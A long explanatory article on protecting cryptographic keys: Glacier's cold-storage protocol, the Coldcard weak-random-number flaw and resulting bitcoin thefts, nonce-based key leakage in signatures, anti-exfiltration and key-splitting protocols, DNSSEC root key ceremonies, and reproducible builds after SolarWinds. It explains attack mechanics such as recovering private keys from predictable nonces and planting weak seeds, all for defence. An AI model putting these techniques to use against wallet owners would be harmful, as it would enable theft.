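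This reasoning suits hashes and addresses better than private keys. Any change to a file changes its whole hash, but a thief's malware could keep the ends of a private key and replace only the middle with characters the thief knows. The thief would then have far less to guess. Comparing the addresses would reveal the change, because an address is a hash of public keys and the altered key has a completely different one. If the malware shows the correct address next to the altered key, the thief can't withdraw money sent to that address, but the owner can't withdraw it with the altered key either. This is one reason to follow Glacier's advice and make a small test withdrawal before depositing the rest.

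### What the laptops have in common

Both laptops run Ubuntu, Bitcoin Core and GlacierScript. Glacier argues that widely trusted software is very unlikely to generate bad keys, and that if it did so on a large scale, the damage to Bitcoin would leave the owner's coins hardly worth protecting. It accepts that a bug might produce a bad key only in rare cases and go unnoticed, but considers this risk too small to justify a second set of programs, which would complicate both the design and the owner's work. It also predicts that most risks, though not this one, will grow as Bitcoin becomes more valuable and attracts better attackers.

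The argument is reasonable for Ubuntu and Bitcoin Core, which have many users, but weaker for GlacierScript, which has few. The Coldcard thefts show that a flaw in a less popular product can ruin its users with little effect on Bitcoin. *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most* (Roberts, 2026) puts Coldcard's share of the hardware-wallet market below 2% and reports that the broader crypto market barely moved. GlacierScript turns the dice rolls into a key, so if it ignored half of the rolls, both laptops would show the same weak key. Its developers rely on the code being short, readable and well commented.

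For owners who need more security, Glacier suggests running the second laptop with a different Bitcoin wallet and an operating system not derived from Linux. It also suggests a separate pair of environments, in a separate location, for every key. It warns that carrying out these extra measures badly may leave an owner less secure than before. If an owner can change only one thing, the best candidate is a second program for deriving the key from the dice rolls, since that step is specific to Glacier and simple enough to write twice.

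According to Glacier's overview, the full protocol costs over $600 in equipment and takes about 8 hours for the first deposit, not counting the time for buying equipment, downloading files, printing and storing the keys. Later deposits and withdrawals take a fraction of that time. Glacier also describes a cheaper version, without the second laptop and the second ordinary computer, for owners willing to accept more risk. Glacier calls the risks that the second laptop guards against small, because malware that plants weak keys would have to get into a factory-new machine that never goes online, either on a USB drive or in the firmware.

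That seems right for the smaller sums. Someone who skips the second laptop should still roll the dice, which cost almost nothing and protect against a different problem.

### How Coldcard came to use the wrong generator

Dice protect against flaws like the Coldcard one described earlier. Coldcard's firmware includes MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. MicroPython's random number function, rng_get(), reads the chip's hardware generator if a build setting is 1, and uses a simple software generator called Yasmarang if it is 0. Coinkite had written its own code for reading the hardware generator, so it set the value to 0. According to Coinkite's technical account, the programmer thought this would leave out both versions of the function.

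The setting did no harm until 2021, when Coinkite moved Coldcard's elliptic-curve calculations to the library that Bitcoin Core uses. Coinkite added another library, libngu, to connect that one to MicroPython, and seed generation began to take its random bytes from libngu. Libngu called a function named rng_get(). Coinkite's hardware code used other names for its functions, so the only rng_get() in the firmware was MicroPython's, which used Yasmarang when the setting was 0.

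Libngu had a safeguard meant to stop the build if no hardware generator was available. Block's engineers found that it checked only whether the setting existed, not its value. The setting existed but was 0, so the build went ahead. Block dates the first affected release to 17 March 2021. CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026), a summary of the manufacturer's 18-page report from November, gives 29 March.

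A software generator calculates each number from its current state, so anyone who knows the starting state can calculate every number that follows. Yasmarang took its starting state from part of the chip's identification number and from timers that had been running since the device was switched on, and it collected nothing unpredictable after that. Libngu then combined Yasmarang's output by XOR with that of a second Yasmarang generator, which always started from constants in the public source code. Glacier's XOR works because at least one of its inputs is unpredictable, whereas a thief could reproduce both of Libngu's inputs.

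The later Mk4, Mk5 and Q models also have separate security chips, which supplied 40 more bytes at start-up. The firmware hashed these bytes, kept only 32 bits of the result, and used them to replace part of the generator's state. Coinkite had added this step as a precaution on top of a hardware generator that it believed was in use.

### Why the tests and reviews passed

Coldcard's health check rejected a random number only if it was identical to the one before it, which rarely happens with a software generator such as Yasmarang. Another test required the 32 random bytes to include at least five different values, which Yasmarang's output also passed easily. The firmware then hashed the bytes twice to make the seed, so the result looked random. But hashing cannot add entropy. If only 2^32 different inputs are possible, there can be at most 2^32 different seeds.

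No test on a single seed could have done better, because a seed chosen from 80,000 possibilities looks the same as one chosen from 2^128. The two cases differ only in the other seeds the device could have produced.

Reviewers of the code had a better chance of finding the flaw, but it was in the connection between two outside components. Coinkite's *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* points out that most reviews concentrate on the cryptography and the Bitcoin-specific code. According to CoinLab, at least 15 independent reviews between 2021 and 2026 missed the flaw, including one with an AI security tool. After the thefts, Coinkite gave the code to three recent AI models, Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6, and none found the flaw. Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #416* (2026) reports, however, that once the flaw was public, several developers immediately reproduced the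 attack with the help of leading AI models.

Coinkite first assumed that the thieves had used AI to find the flaw. In its November report, the company says that nobody knows how they found it, and it offers no evidence that they used AI.

A simple test might have caught the problem in the older models. A tester switches the device on, creates a seed, records the first address, switches the device off and repeats the process. In this test a match indicates a fault, because two independent 128-bit seeds should never coincide. With N equally likely seeds, the first repeat comes after about √(πN/2) attempts on average. If the timer that varied most was the only thing that changed between starts, as Block suspects for the Mk2 and Mk3, each device had at most 80,000 possible seeds. A repeat would then have appeared after about 350 starts, which would take about three hours at half a minute each.

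The same test would have been much harder on the later models. Even if the timer values had been identical every time, the 32 bits from the security chips would have delayed the first repeat until about 82,000 starts. A malicious device could also avoid repeats altogether by counting the seeds it had made and using the count in its calculation.

Coinkite's more direct repair makes the build fail unless rng_get() comes from the hardware code. It also leaves MicroPython's software generator out of the firmware. CoinLab says Keylabs, an outside reviewer, confirmed the repair in four firmware files in October.

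### How many seeds a thief had to try

Coinkite's estimates of about 40 bits for the older models and 72 for the later ones assume that the thief doesn't know the timer values. Block calculated upper limits under several assumptions, and the ones below assume that the thief knows the chip's identification number and how many times the device had already called the generator. The times assume that the thief tries a million seeds a second, which is an invented but plausible speed.

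| Models | What the thief knows about the timers | Seeds to try, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mk2, Mk3 | All the values | 1 | None |
| Mk2, Mk3 | The clock values, but not the fast counter | 80,000, or 2^16.3 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Mk2, Mk3 | Nothing | 2^40.7 | 20 days |
| Mk4, Mk5, Q | All the values | 2^32 | 72 minutes |
| Mk4, Mk5, Q | Nothing | 2^73.3 | 360 million years |
| Intended design | Not applicable | 2^128 | 10^25 years |

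The limit of 2^40.7 is the product of 80,000 counter values, 86,400 seconds in a day and 256 fractions of a second. Block calls this limit loose because the timers depend on one another and probably cover a much smaller range. It suspects that the clock on the older models starts at the same value every time, which would leave only the 80,000 counter values.

The firmware used only 32 bits of the chip's number and combined them with the counter into a single 32-bit value. If the clock always starts at the same value, a thief who doesn't know the chip's number can therefore try all 4.3 billion combined values in 72 minutes at the assumed speed. The same search would cover every older Coldcard with the same history of calls.

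For the later models, a thief could have to guess anywhere between 32 and 73 bits, depending on how well they can reconstruct the timers. Block thinks a thief could narrow down the timer values on other people's Coldcards by taking measurements on their own, but says this needs testing on real hardware. CoinLab notes that nobody has independently established the 72-bit figure. Owners of these models should assume 32 bits, because moving to a new seed takes only an hour or two, and they could lose all their bitcoin if they wrongly assume the higher figure.

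### The thefts

The thieves could test each guessed seed by deriving its addresses and looking them up in Bitcoin's public ledger. If an address held money, they had the key to it.

The thefts began on 29 July 2026, when thieves emptied 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes and took 1,082.65 bitcoins, then worth about $70.2 million (ThaiCERT, 2026, *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft*). Galaxy Research, a crypto research firm, linked the thefts to Coldcard from the pattern of the transfers. After two more waves, Galaxy counted 1,367 bitcoins stolen from 4,585 addresses (Jacobs, 2026, *A Coldcard firmware flaw let hackers drain $70 million in Bitcoin*). The latest total, reported by CoinLab on 24 November, is 1,778.84 bitcoins from more than 8,600 addresses, worth about $115 million at the July price.

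Coinkite has linked reports of losses to 242 customer accounts, or about 0.2% of its estimated users. It expects the true number to be higher because it has no record of who owns which wallet. It released fixed firmware for all affected models on 31 July, but an update cannot strengthen an existing seed, so owners have to create a new one and move their money.

Owners who had entered at least 50 fair dice rolls were safe from this flaw if they kept the rolls private, since anyone who saw them could enter them too. Fewer rolls gave less protection. Twenty rolls carry about 52 bits, so one machine testing a million seeds a second would take 116 years to try every possible sequence, but a thousand such machines would take only six weeks.

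A strong passphrase also protected its owner. A passphrase is an extra secret that the wallet combines with the seed to derive its keys. *Towards new self custody best practices* reports that many owners narrowly escaped losses because they had added enough dice rolls or a good passphrase. Passphrases also carry a risk, because a wallet accepts any passphrase, even a mistyped one, and each opens a different wallet. Coinkite therefore tells owners to check the wallet's fingerprint, a short identifier, before they deposit anything.

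### Checking derivation and checking randomness

A wallet first obtains a random value, then derives the seed, keys and addresses from it. Comparing the results from two machines checks only the derivation, because both machines start from the same random value. The comparison can't show how many other values were possible, so a weak Coldcard seed passes it. Block warns that moving such a seed to another wallet does not make it safe.

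The two precautions in Glacier therefore cover different faults:

| Fault | Effect of the dice rolls | Result of comparing two machines |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's random numbers are predictable | The key stays strong | Match |
| One machine ignores the dice and shows a planted key | None | Mismatch |
| Both machines use the same faulty derivation program | None, if the program ignores the rolls | Match |
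| The owner sorts the dice rolls | Weaker, but the computer's number makes up for it | Match |

The flaw also affected secrets other than seeds. Coldcard can split a seed into parts by XORing it with a random mask, and one option took that mask from the faulty generator. A thief who found the part containing the masked seed could try the possible masks and recover the seed, even if the seed was generated with dice rolls.

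Using several Coldcards did not necessarily help. If a payment needs signatures from two of three devices and two of them generated their keys with the flaw, a thief who works out both keys can spend the money. Block advises having enough sound devices to form a quorum. In a two-of-three group that means at least two, so the flaw exposes at most one of the two keys a thief needs.

Such groups were harder to attack before the first payment from their address. Most addresses of this kind are hashes of a script that lists all the public keys, so a thief who knows only the address has to guess all the keys together. With three keys of 40 bits each, there are up to 2^120 combinations. The first payment publishes the script, and the thief can then check each key separately, so finding two of them takes only about 2^41 attempts. Glacier's test withdrawal would also publish the script, which is harmless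 with strong keys.

### Randomness that no device can cancel

An owner can fix the weakness in the first stage by supplying the randomness from outside, and the weakness in the second by recomputing the derivation on another machine. Both are necessary. *verify-coldcard-dice-seed*, a program for checking Coldcards, explains how a fake device could generate wallets that its maker can find. The device chooses 30 bits at random and calculates the rest of the seed from them by a secret rule. The seed words look random, but there are only about a billion possible wallets, and the maker can watch them all. If the owner enters dice rolls, the fake device can ignore them, and the owner won't notice without recomputing the seed.

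This is harder to get right when the device mixes in its own randomness. XOR preserves the dice's entropy only if the device chooses its number independently of the rolls. Suppose the dice give 0110 and the device's maker wants the key to be 1010. A device that already has the rolls can supply 1100 as its "random" number, because 0110 XOR 1100 is 1010. If the owner copies that number to a second, untampered machine, it will also calculate 1010, so the outputs will match even though the dice added no entropy to the key.

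A Glacier user should write down the number from /dev/random before typing any dice rolls into either laptop. Otherwise, a tampered laptop could use the rolls to choose a number that produces a particular key. Hashing the two values together is safer than XOR because the laptop can't easily work backwards from a chosen key to the number that produces it. It can still try a million numbers and keep the one that gives the most convenient result for an attacker, but this weakens the key by only about 20 bits.

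A hardware wallet could show a hash of its random number before the owner enters the dice rolls, and reveal the number afterwards. A second computer could then check that the number matches the hash, which would show that the wallet didn't change it after seeing the rolls, and recompute the seed. CoinLab says new Coldcard seeds combine the user's input with three hardware sources. This protects better against a failure of any one source, but the owner can recompute the seed to check it only if the device also reveals what those sources supplied.

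The simplest method is to take all of the key's randomness from dice rolls. Coldcard has a mode for this, and its manufacturer, Coinkite, publishes the derivation method and a script for repeating it. The owner enters the same rolls on the device and in the checking program and compares the recovery phrases. *verify-coldcard-dice-seed* compares the addresses too, because a fake device could derive the right phrase and then show addresses from someone else's seed. A checking program by another author is better than the manufacturer's, which may contain the same mistake as the device. With dice alone, however, there is no other source of randomness to compensate if the owner sorts the rolls or records them carelessly.

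### Checking the real seed or a practice one

Recomputing a seed on an ordinary computer exposes it to any malware there, which defeats the purpose of a hardware wallet. *verify-coldcard-dice-seed* therefore tells owners to test the device with practice rolls and then to create the real seed on the device alone. According to its instructions, the device cannot distinguish a test from the creation of a real seed.

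A malicious device could generate its first ten seeds correctly and tamper with the eleventh, which would defeat an owner who tests the device before creating the real seed. An owner can counter this by choosing the real seed at random from a batch. The owner creates ten seeds from separate sets of dice rolls, 500 rolls in all, and writes down each phrase with its first few addresses. The owner then uses a die or a shuffled pack of numbered cards to pick which seed to keep, and recomputes the other nine. A device that tampers with one seed has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping detection, and a device that tampers with more than one is certain to fail the check.

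Glacier's second laptop never goes online, so the owner can recompute the real keys on it and detect a planted one every time, unless both laptops have the same fault. A compromise is to create the seed on a hardware wallet and recompute it once on a new laptop that stays offline permanently. The two machines have different chips and software, and the owner pays for about one laptop and the wallet.

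## Checking signatures made by an untrusted device

A hardware wallet with a strong, correctly derived key can still leak the key in the signature it makes for a payment. Keeping the device offline doesn't prevent this, because the owner has to publish the signature to spend the money.

### How a nonce gives away the key

Bitcoin's ECDSA signatures use points on an elliptic curve. Adding k copies of a fixed point G gives another point, kG. Computing kG is quick, but recovering k from kG should be infeasible when the numbers are large. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point dG.

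To sign a message, a device hashes it to a number h and picks a nonce k. It takes the horizontal coordinate of kG as r, then calculates

s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

Here n is the number of different multiples of G, and "mod n" means that only the remainder after dividing by n matters. The signature is the pair (r, s). Everyone can see h, r and s, so the equation has two unknowns, d and k. Anyone who learns k can solve for the private key:

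d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

A small textbook curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with remainders after division by 17, shows how a known nonce reveals the private key. The point G = (5, 1) has 19 multiples, so n = 19, and the remainders below are after division by 19. Suppose the private key d is 6, the hash h is 5 and the nonce is 3. The point 3G is (10, 6), so r = 10. Then h + r × d = 65, which leaves a remainder of 8. The value of s is 9, because 3 × 9 = 27 also leaves 8. A thief who sees the signature (10, 9) and knows the nonce calculates 9 × 3 − 5 = 22, which leaves 3. The private key must also leave 3 when multiplied by 10, so it is 6, because 10 × 6 = 60 = 3 × 19 + 3.

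In real signatures, n is about 2^256, so nobody can guess a random nonce. But a thief who knows the nonce can do the calculation just as easily.

Verifying the signature doesn't protect the owner, because it doesn't reveal the nonce k. The verifier only reconstructs the point kG from the signature and the public key and checks that its coordinate is r. The software receiving the signature therefore can't distinguish a predictable nonce from an honest one, as Wuille (2020) points out in *Overview of anti-covert-channel signing techniques*. The thief needs no contact with the device, only access to Bitcoin's public ledger.

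Block's *Got your keys, got your coins* describes an attack of this kind that the company's engineers developed in 2021. The attack spreads the key over a few signatures and still works if some are missing or out of order. The attacker has to control the wallet's firmware, for example through an insider or a stolen firmware-signing key. Block considers this difficult but possible.

### Repeating a signature with a deterministic nonce

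Two honest devices that pick random nonces will sign the same message differently, so comparing their signatures doesn't show whether either device was tampered with. *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (Pornin, 2013), usually known as RFC 6979, describes a way to avoid this problem. The device computes the nonce by feeding the private key and the message's hash into a generator built from hash functions. Nobody without the key can predict the nonce, but every device with the same key and message gets the same nonce and therefore produces the same signature. Existing software can verify these signatures without changes.

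The owner loads the key onto a second device of a different make, signs the message on both and publishes the signature only if the two match. Both devices must follow exactly the same signing rules. For example, Bitcoin Core repeats the calculation with a counter until it gets a slightly shorter signature, so about half of its signatures differ from those of an untampered wallet that follows the standard without this step.

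The method does not help an owner who has only one device. Recomputing the nonce requires the private key, so a maker's claim that its wallet uses RFC 6979 is unverified until someone repeats the calculation on another device. Wuille mentions spot checks, in which a tester gives the device a key that the tester also knows and compares the results. These have the same weakness as practice seeds, since a device can use the correct nonce for small test payments and a tampered one for a large payment. An owner can also recompute old signatures later, because the ledger keeps them. That may reveal the tampering in time to move any remaining money, but a thief could already have the key.

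Using a second device creates a second copy of the key that someone could steal. The second device should stay offline and only show its signature for comparison. If the first device hasn't been tampered with, a tampered second device can't leak the key through a signature, because any signature that differs from the first is never published.

Deterministic nonces also expose a device to induced faults, because it uses the same nonce each time it signs the same message. Wuille describes how an attacker with physical access could request the same signature twice and disturb the chip during one of the calculations so that r is wrong. The two signatures then give two equations with the same two unknowns. In the small example, a fault that changed r from 10 to 4 would change s from 9 to 16, and the attacker could solve for the key, 6. The device can prevent this by verifying each signature before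 releasing it, which takes extra time. Mixing fresh randomness into the nonce also protects against faults, but then signatures from honest devices no longer match, so even spot checks become impossible.

The two devices also need separately written signing code. If both load the same tampered library, they will generate the same predictable nonce and their signatures will match despite the tampering. This is a realistic concern for hardware wallets because some brands share a cryptographic library.

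### The two variants of ML-DSA

ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard that NIST published in 2024 as FIPS 204, uses a secret one-time mask in each signature. Anyone who learns the mask can calculate enough of the private key to forge signatures, so a tampered device could leak the key through the mask, much as it could through the nonce in ECDSA.

The device derives the mask from the message, a 32-byte value and a secret in the private key. In the deterministic variant, the 32-byte value is all zeros, so two devices with the same key must produce identical signatures for the same message. In the "hedged" variant, which is the default, the value is random, so the signatures of two honest devices will differ. The same procedure verifies both variants, so nobody can tell from a signature which one the device used.

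An operator who wants to compare ML-DSA signatures therefore has to choose the deterministic variant on both devices. The standard advises against this variant where an attacker could induce faults in the device or measure its physical behaviour, unless something else prevents these attacks, so both devices need physical protection. Signatures from two hedged devices would also be comparable if the operator entered the same random value into both, much as Glacier's users copy a random number from one laptop to the other. However, the standard allows this only for testing.

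### Letting the host contribute to the nonce

An owner can avoid the second copy of the key by having the host, the computer or phone that sends transactions to the signing device, help choose the nonce. Sending the device a random number t to add to its own number k₀ doesn't work, because a tampered device can choose the total first and then claim that k₀ was the total minus t. A tampered laptop can cancel out dice rolls it has already seen in much the same way.

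The order of the messages solves this. In one of the protocols that Wuille sets out:

1. The host picks a random number t and sends the device the message and a hash of t.
2. The device calculates k₀ from its private key, the message and that hash, and sends back the point k₀G.
3. The host reveals t.
4. The device checks t against the hash and signs with the nonce k = k₀ + t.
5. The host checks that the signature is valid and that its point kG equals k₀G + tG.

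Suppose in the small example the device sends the point 9G and the host then reveals 13. The nonce must be 9 + 13 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 19. The host can add 9G and 13G and confirm that the result is 3G, the point in the signature, without learning the 9.

The device commits to k₀ before it receives t. Its maker may be able to predict k₀ but not t, so the final nonce is safe if the host is honest. The hash in the first step protects an honest device from a tampered host. Without it, the host could request the same signature twice with different values of t. The two nonces would differ by a known amount, which would let the host calculate the private key. The hash prevents this because a new t also produces a new k₀.

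The device has to remember k₀ between messages, which is hard to do safely on simple devices. In a variant, the exchange is split into two separate requests, and the device recalculates k₀ for the second. *Nonce blinding protocol for hardware wallets and airgapped signers*, a discussion on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, reports working versions of a similar protocol for ECDSA and for the BitBox02 wallet. BitBox02 and Blockstream's Jade wallet have since adopted this kind of protection.

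A version with only one exchange suits wallets that communicate by QR code, but it is weaker. The device knows t before it commits to k₀, so it can try different values of k₀ until the signature contains a few bits of its choice. Choosing eight bits per signature takes 256 attempts on average, and 16 such signatures could carry a 128-bit seed.

Even in the stronger versions, a device can leak a little information through the signatures it completes, by pretending to crash until a new t gives a signature that encodes what it is leaking. Leaking one bit per signature requires failing half the time, and leaking eight requires failing 255 times out of 256. In the two-request variant, the host can retry with the same t, so the device can't choose among signatures. If the device keeps failing, the owner should treat it as malicious.

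The protocol gives no protection if the host is tampered with as well. This is more likely when one company supplies both the wallet and its app, because a single intruder there could alter both. An owner can reduce this risk by using host software from another developer.

The protocol also does not protect against a weak original key. In a message quoted by O'Connor (2020), the cryptographer Tim Ruffing objected that a malicious device could generate a predictable seed instead. He had seen no argument that tampered signing was the more realistic attack, and he was hesitant to deploy protection for signing alone. Owners can guard against a predictable seed separately by supplying dice rolls and recomputing the seed. Wuille said in 2020 that he knew of no security proofs for any of these protocols.

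### Splitting the key between chips

Splitting the key removes the need to trust any one device with it. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, the multi-chip device mentioned earlier. It has 120 smartcard chips, arranged in 40 groups of three from different manufacturers. Each chip in a group holds one share of the key, and the group can sign only if all three take part.

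To generate a key, each chip picks a random share and multiplies G by it to get a public point. The chips exchange hashes of these points before they exchange the points themselves. Each chip then checks every point against its hash and stops if any doesn't match. The sum of the points is the public key. The private key is the sum of the shares, but no chip calculates it. With n = 19, shares of 4, 9 and 12 would add up to 25, giving a private key of 25 modulo 19, or 6.

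The exchange of hashes stops a tampered chip from waiting for the other two chips' points and then choosing its own so that the total matches a private key it knows. If one chip is honest and picks its share at random, the private key is unpredictable even if the other two work together.

Signing works in a similar way. The host asks each chip for a public point made from a secret nonce and adds up the points to get R. It then sends all the chips R and the hash of the message. Each chip calculates the same number e by hashing these together with a counter, and returns

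σᵢ = rᵢ − xᵢ × e (mod n)

where xᵢ is the chip's share and rᵢ is its nonce. The host adds up the results. Because the equation contains only a subtraction and a multiplication by a public number, the total is what a single device with the whole key and the combined nonce would have produced. This is a Schnorr signature. ECDSA is harder to split because it divides by the nonce.

A tampered chip can leak its own share but can't predict the combined nonce, since an honest chip contributes to it. Each chip rejects a counter value it has already used, because two signatures with the same nonce would reveal its share. The host can find a chip that returns wrong results by checking each chip's answer against that chip's public points.

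Signing took about 517 milliseconds however many chips took part, because they work at the same time. That figure excludes the nonce points, which took 169 milliseconds each on average but which the host can collect in advance. But key generation took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one, and each additional chip added about 90 milliseconds. With all 40 groups working, the prototype made 77 signatures a second.

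Chips from different manufacturers can still fail together because they all run the same code with the same cryptographic settings. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that an error in either could undermine the whole system. They suggest loading the code at the separate factories or at a trusted offline site. The 40 groups provide no more protection than one. Each contains chips from the same three makers, and groups can share a key to handle more requests, so an attacker needs to compromise only one complete group.

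The signing protocol also has a theoretical weakness, because its security proof covers only a constant number of signing requests and the guarantee shrinks rapidly with each one. In 2020, Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues published an efficient attack on several related schemes, in which the attacker opens a few hundred signing sessions at once and combines the answers to forge an additional signature. Myst appears to be vulnerable if an attacker controls an authorised host, because the host can collect nonce points in advance and the chips can't check their sum. The attack would not reveal the key. A system built today would be safer with a newer scheme designed to resist the attack, such as FROST or MuSig2.

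A multisignature wallet divides control among several keys with much simpler cryptography. Block's Bitkey wallet has three complete keys, one each on the company's servers, the customer's phone and a hardware device, and any two can authorise a payment. If the hardware device leaks its key through its nonces, a thief still needs a second key to spend the money.

### Choosing a method

The table assumes that the owner or operator follows each method correctly. It doesn't count backups as copies.

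| | Repeat the signature on a second device | Host contributes to the nonce | Split the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable nonces | Detects them before publication | Detects signatures that ignore the host's number | Prevents them if one chip is honest |
| Complete copies of the key | At least two | One | None |
| Weak original key | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Prevents it if the chips generate the key together |
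| Effect of a shared compromise | Both devices produce the same leaking signature | Host and device leak the key without any warning | The attacker obtains all the shares |

Host contributions suit someone with a single wallet, because they take very little extra work and need no second copy of the key. Repeating signatures makes more sense for an organisation that already keeps its key in several devices for backup. Splitting the key between chips offers the most protection, but the chips should generate the key together, because splitting an existing weak key doesn't make it stronger.

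### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names, can reject forged answers. Resolvers ultimately rely on one key at the top of the system, the root key signing key. IANA, a function of the internet's coordinating body ICANN, uses it to sign other keys, which the company Verisign uses every day to sign the top-level records.

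IANA keeps the private key in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices for storing and using keys, at sites in Virginia and California. Staff and outside participants meet every quarter to sign the keys for a later period. The most recent ceremony took place in Culpeper, Virginia, on 12 November 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the script, footage from three cameras, the signing logs and the operating system with its hash. The participants also check the input. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the computer displays the hash of Verisign's request as words that people can read aloud and compare.

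IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate an HSM. The officers come from organisations unconnected with ICANN or Verisign, and each has a credential for the device. The policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for all smartcards, so the protection comes from keeping the cards physically separate. Another seven people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to recover that key.

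This arrangement splits access to the signing key but not the key itself. Once three officers have unlocked an HSM, it holds and uses the whole key, unlike a chip in Myst. Each site also receives two backup HSMs with complete copies of the key. The policy doesn't require a second device to repeat the signatures.

The 2026 change of key shows how hardware constrains these choices. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) reports that the manufacturer of IANA's previous HSM, the Keyper PLUS, decided to stop making it. The Keyper could not export its private key to another maker's device, so replacing the hardware meant replacing the key. IANA chose the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 and generated the new key on 26 April 2024 (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2*, 2024).

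IANA first published the new key in January 2025, to give resolvers time to adopt it. By July 2026, ICANN reported that over 95% of the resolvers that send data on this had adopted it. Signing with the key began on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says that ICANN declared the change complete four days later and was assessing reports of some affected systems. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

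For now, the root key can't leak through nonces because DNSSEC's form of RSA signature doesn't use them. Each message has exactly one valid signature of this form, so a tampered HSM can't hide information by choosing among signatures, and verifying the signature in the ordinary way is as good as comparing it with a second device's output. The main remaining concern is how one HSM generated the key. IANA relies on the device's certification for this, but certification did not prevent the ROCA weakness.

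One supplier's hardware now protects both levels of root signing. Wessels (2025), in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, announced that Verisign would also use Thales HSMs from July 2025. Both organisations had previously used the Keyper, so they already shared this weakness, and the change was a chance to remove it. IANA also considered a Utimaco HSM suitable, but preferred the Thales Luna for its built-in screen and dedicated backup device.

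Nonces will start to matter when the root moves to ECDSA. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) schedules the new key for 2027 and the final removal of the RSA key for 2030. After a public consultation, ICANN confirmed in *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) that it would go ahead and expected to be ready in the second quarter of 2027. The proposal discusses risks such as incompatible resolvers and oversized responses, but not risks from nonces. ICANN will test ECDSA on the HSMs beforehand, but a device could behave correctly in tests and choose predictable nonces later.

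IANA could check each signature by repeating it on a second HSM, provided that both use deterministic nonces. Ideally the second would come from another maker, because two Thales devices could share a flaw, but the Luna backs up its keys only to Thales devices. If IANA wants another maker's HSM to hold the key, or several devices to generate it in shares, it has to arrange this before it creates the key in 2027.

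## Rebuilding signed software and checking its compiler

A valid signature on a program shows that someone with the publisher's private key signed that exact file, but not that the file was built from the source code the publisher's programmers wrote and reviewed. Publishers sign a program after building it, so if malware alters the program during the build, the signature covers the alteration too.

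### The SolarWinds attack

The American company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. By early 2020, attackers had placed malware on the server that built Orion. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the malware kept checking whether a new build of Orion had started. When one did, it replaced a source file with a version that contained a backdoor, and put the original back after the compiler had finished. Before replacing the file, it checked the original's hash, because a mismatched replacement could have made the build fail and alerted the programmers.

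The backdoor was never in SolarWinds' source repository, so nobody could have found it by reviewing the code there. SolarWinds signed the altered program as usual and distributed it in updates between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor in December while investigating a break-in on its own network.

If SolarWinds had also compiled the source on an uninfected machine, and the build had been deterministic, the two compiled files would have differed. The company has since rebuilt its system around this idea, using three environments. The standard environment signs a record of every build step and stores it in a database that nobody can alter. The build jobs then go to a validation environment, which has no internet connection and is open to only a few operations staff. A security environment scans the product before release.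 The company creates machines for a single task and then destroys them, so malware can't remain on them until the next build.

SolarWinds also changed how it compiles all its products to make the output deterministic. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, said in 2021 that the point of parallel builds with separate staff was to compare the results, so that an attacker would have to tamper with every build. The company hasn't specified in its public summary which files it compares. The three environments share their source code and owner, so the arrangement offers little protection against an attacker who changes the source.

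### How to make a build reproducible

Orion's source code isn't public, so customers have to take SolarWinds's word for the comparison. Anyone can repeat the build of an open-source program if the publisher has made it reproducible. The procedure has six steps.

1. **Pin the source and the tools.** The publisher records the exact revision of the source by its hash, because a version label can later be moved to a different revision. The record also needs the exact version of the compiler and of every library and tool. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, traced one mismatch to Cython, a tool that translates Python into C. The publisher had used version 3.2.3, and the rebuild used 3.2.6 because the package didn't specify a version.
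2. **Remove traces of the time and the machine.** Many tools write the current time into their output. The Reproducible Builds project, which has promoted this practice since 2015, defined a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH that gives tools a fixed time to use instead, often that of the last change to the source. Folder names, language settings and the number of processor cores can also end up in the output.
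3. **Fix the order.** An operating system can list the files in a folder in any order, so an archive made from an unsorted list may differ between machines. Parallel tasks can also finish in a different order each time. The build script has to sort such lists and set the seed of any tool that uses random numbers.
4. **Build twice under different conditions.** Two builds on one machine on the same afternoon may match by luck. The publisher should change the date, folder, user name and number of cores between them. If the files differ, a free tool called diffoscope unpacks them and shows where.
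5. **Have independent parties rebuild the program.** Each of them fetches the source separately, uses the recorded tools and publishes a signed statement of the resulting hash.
6. **Require agreement.** The publisher signs a release only if its own builds match. Users install a file only if enough of the rebuilders they trust have published the same hash.

Rebuilders can't reproduce the publisher's signature because they don't have the private key. Instead, they compare the files with the signature left out, or copy the publisher's signature onto the rebuilt file and check that it is still valid. For this check, F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, can take the signature from the developer's finished app or from a stored copy.

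Timestamps are the most common obstacle. In *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025) counted 422 documented problems in packages for Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Timestamps accounted for 30%, randomness for 17% and folder paths for 16%. Drexel and colleagues also found a timestamp problem in fwupd, the standard Linux program for updating firmware, in the header of a compressed file. The fwupd developers accepted their correction, which helps every Linux distribution that includes the program.

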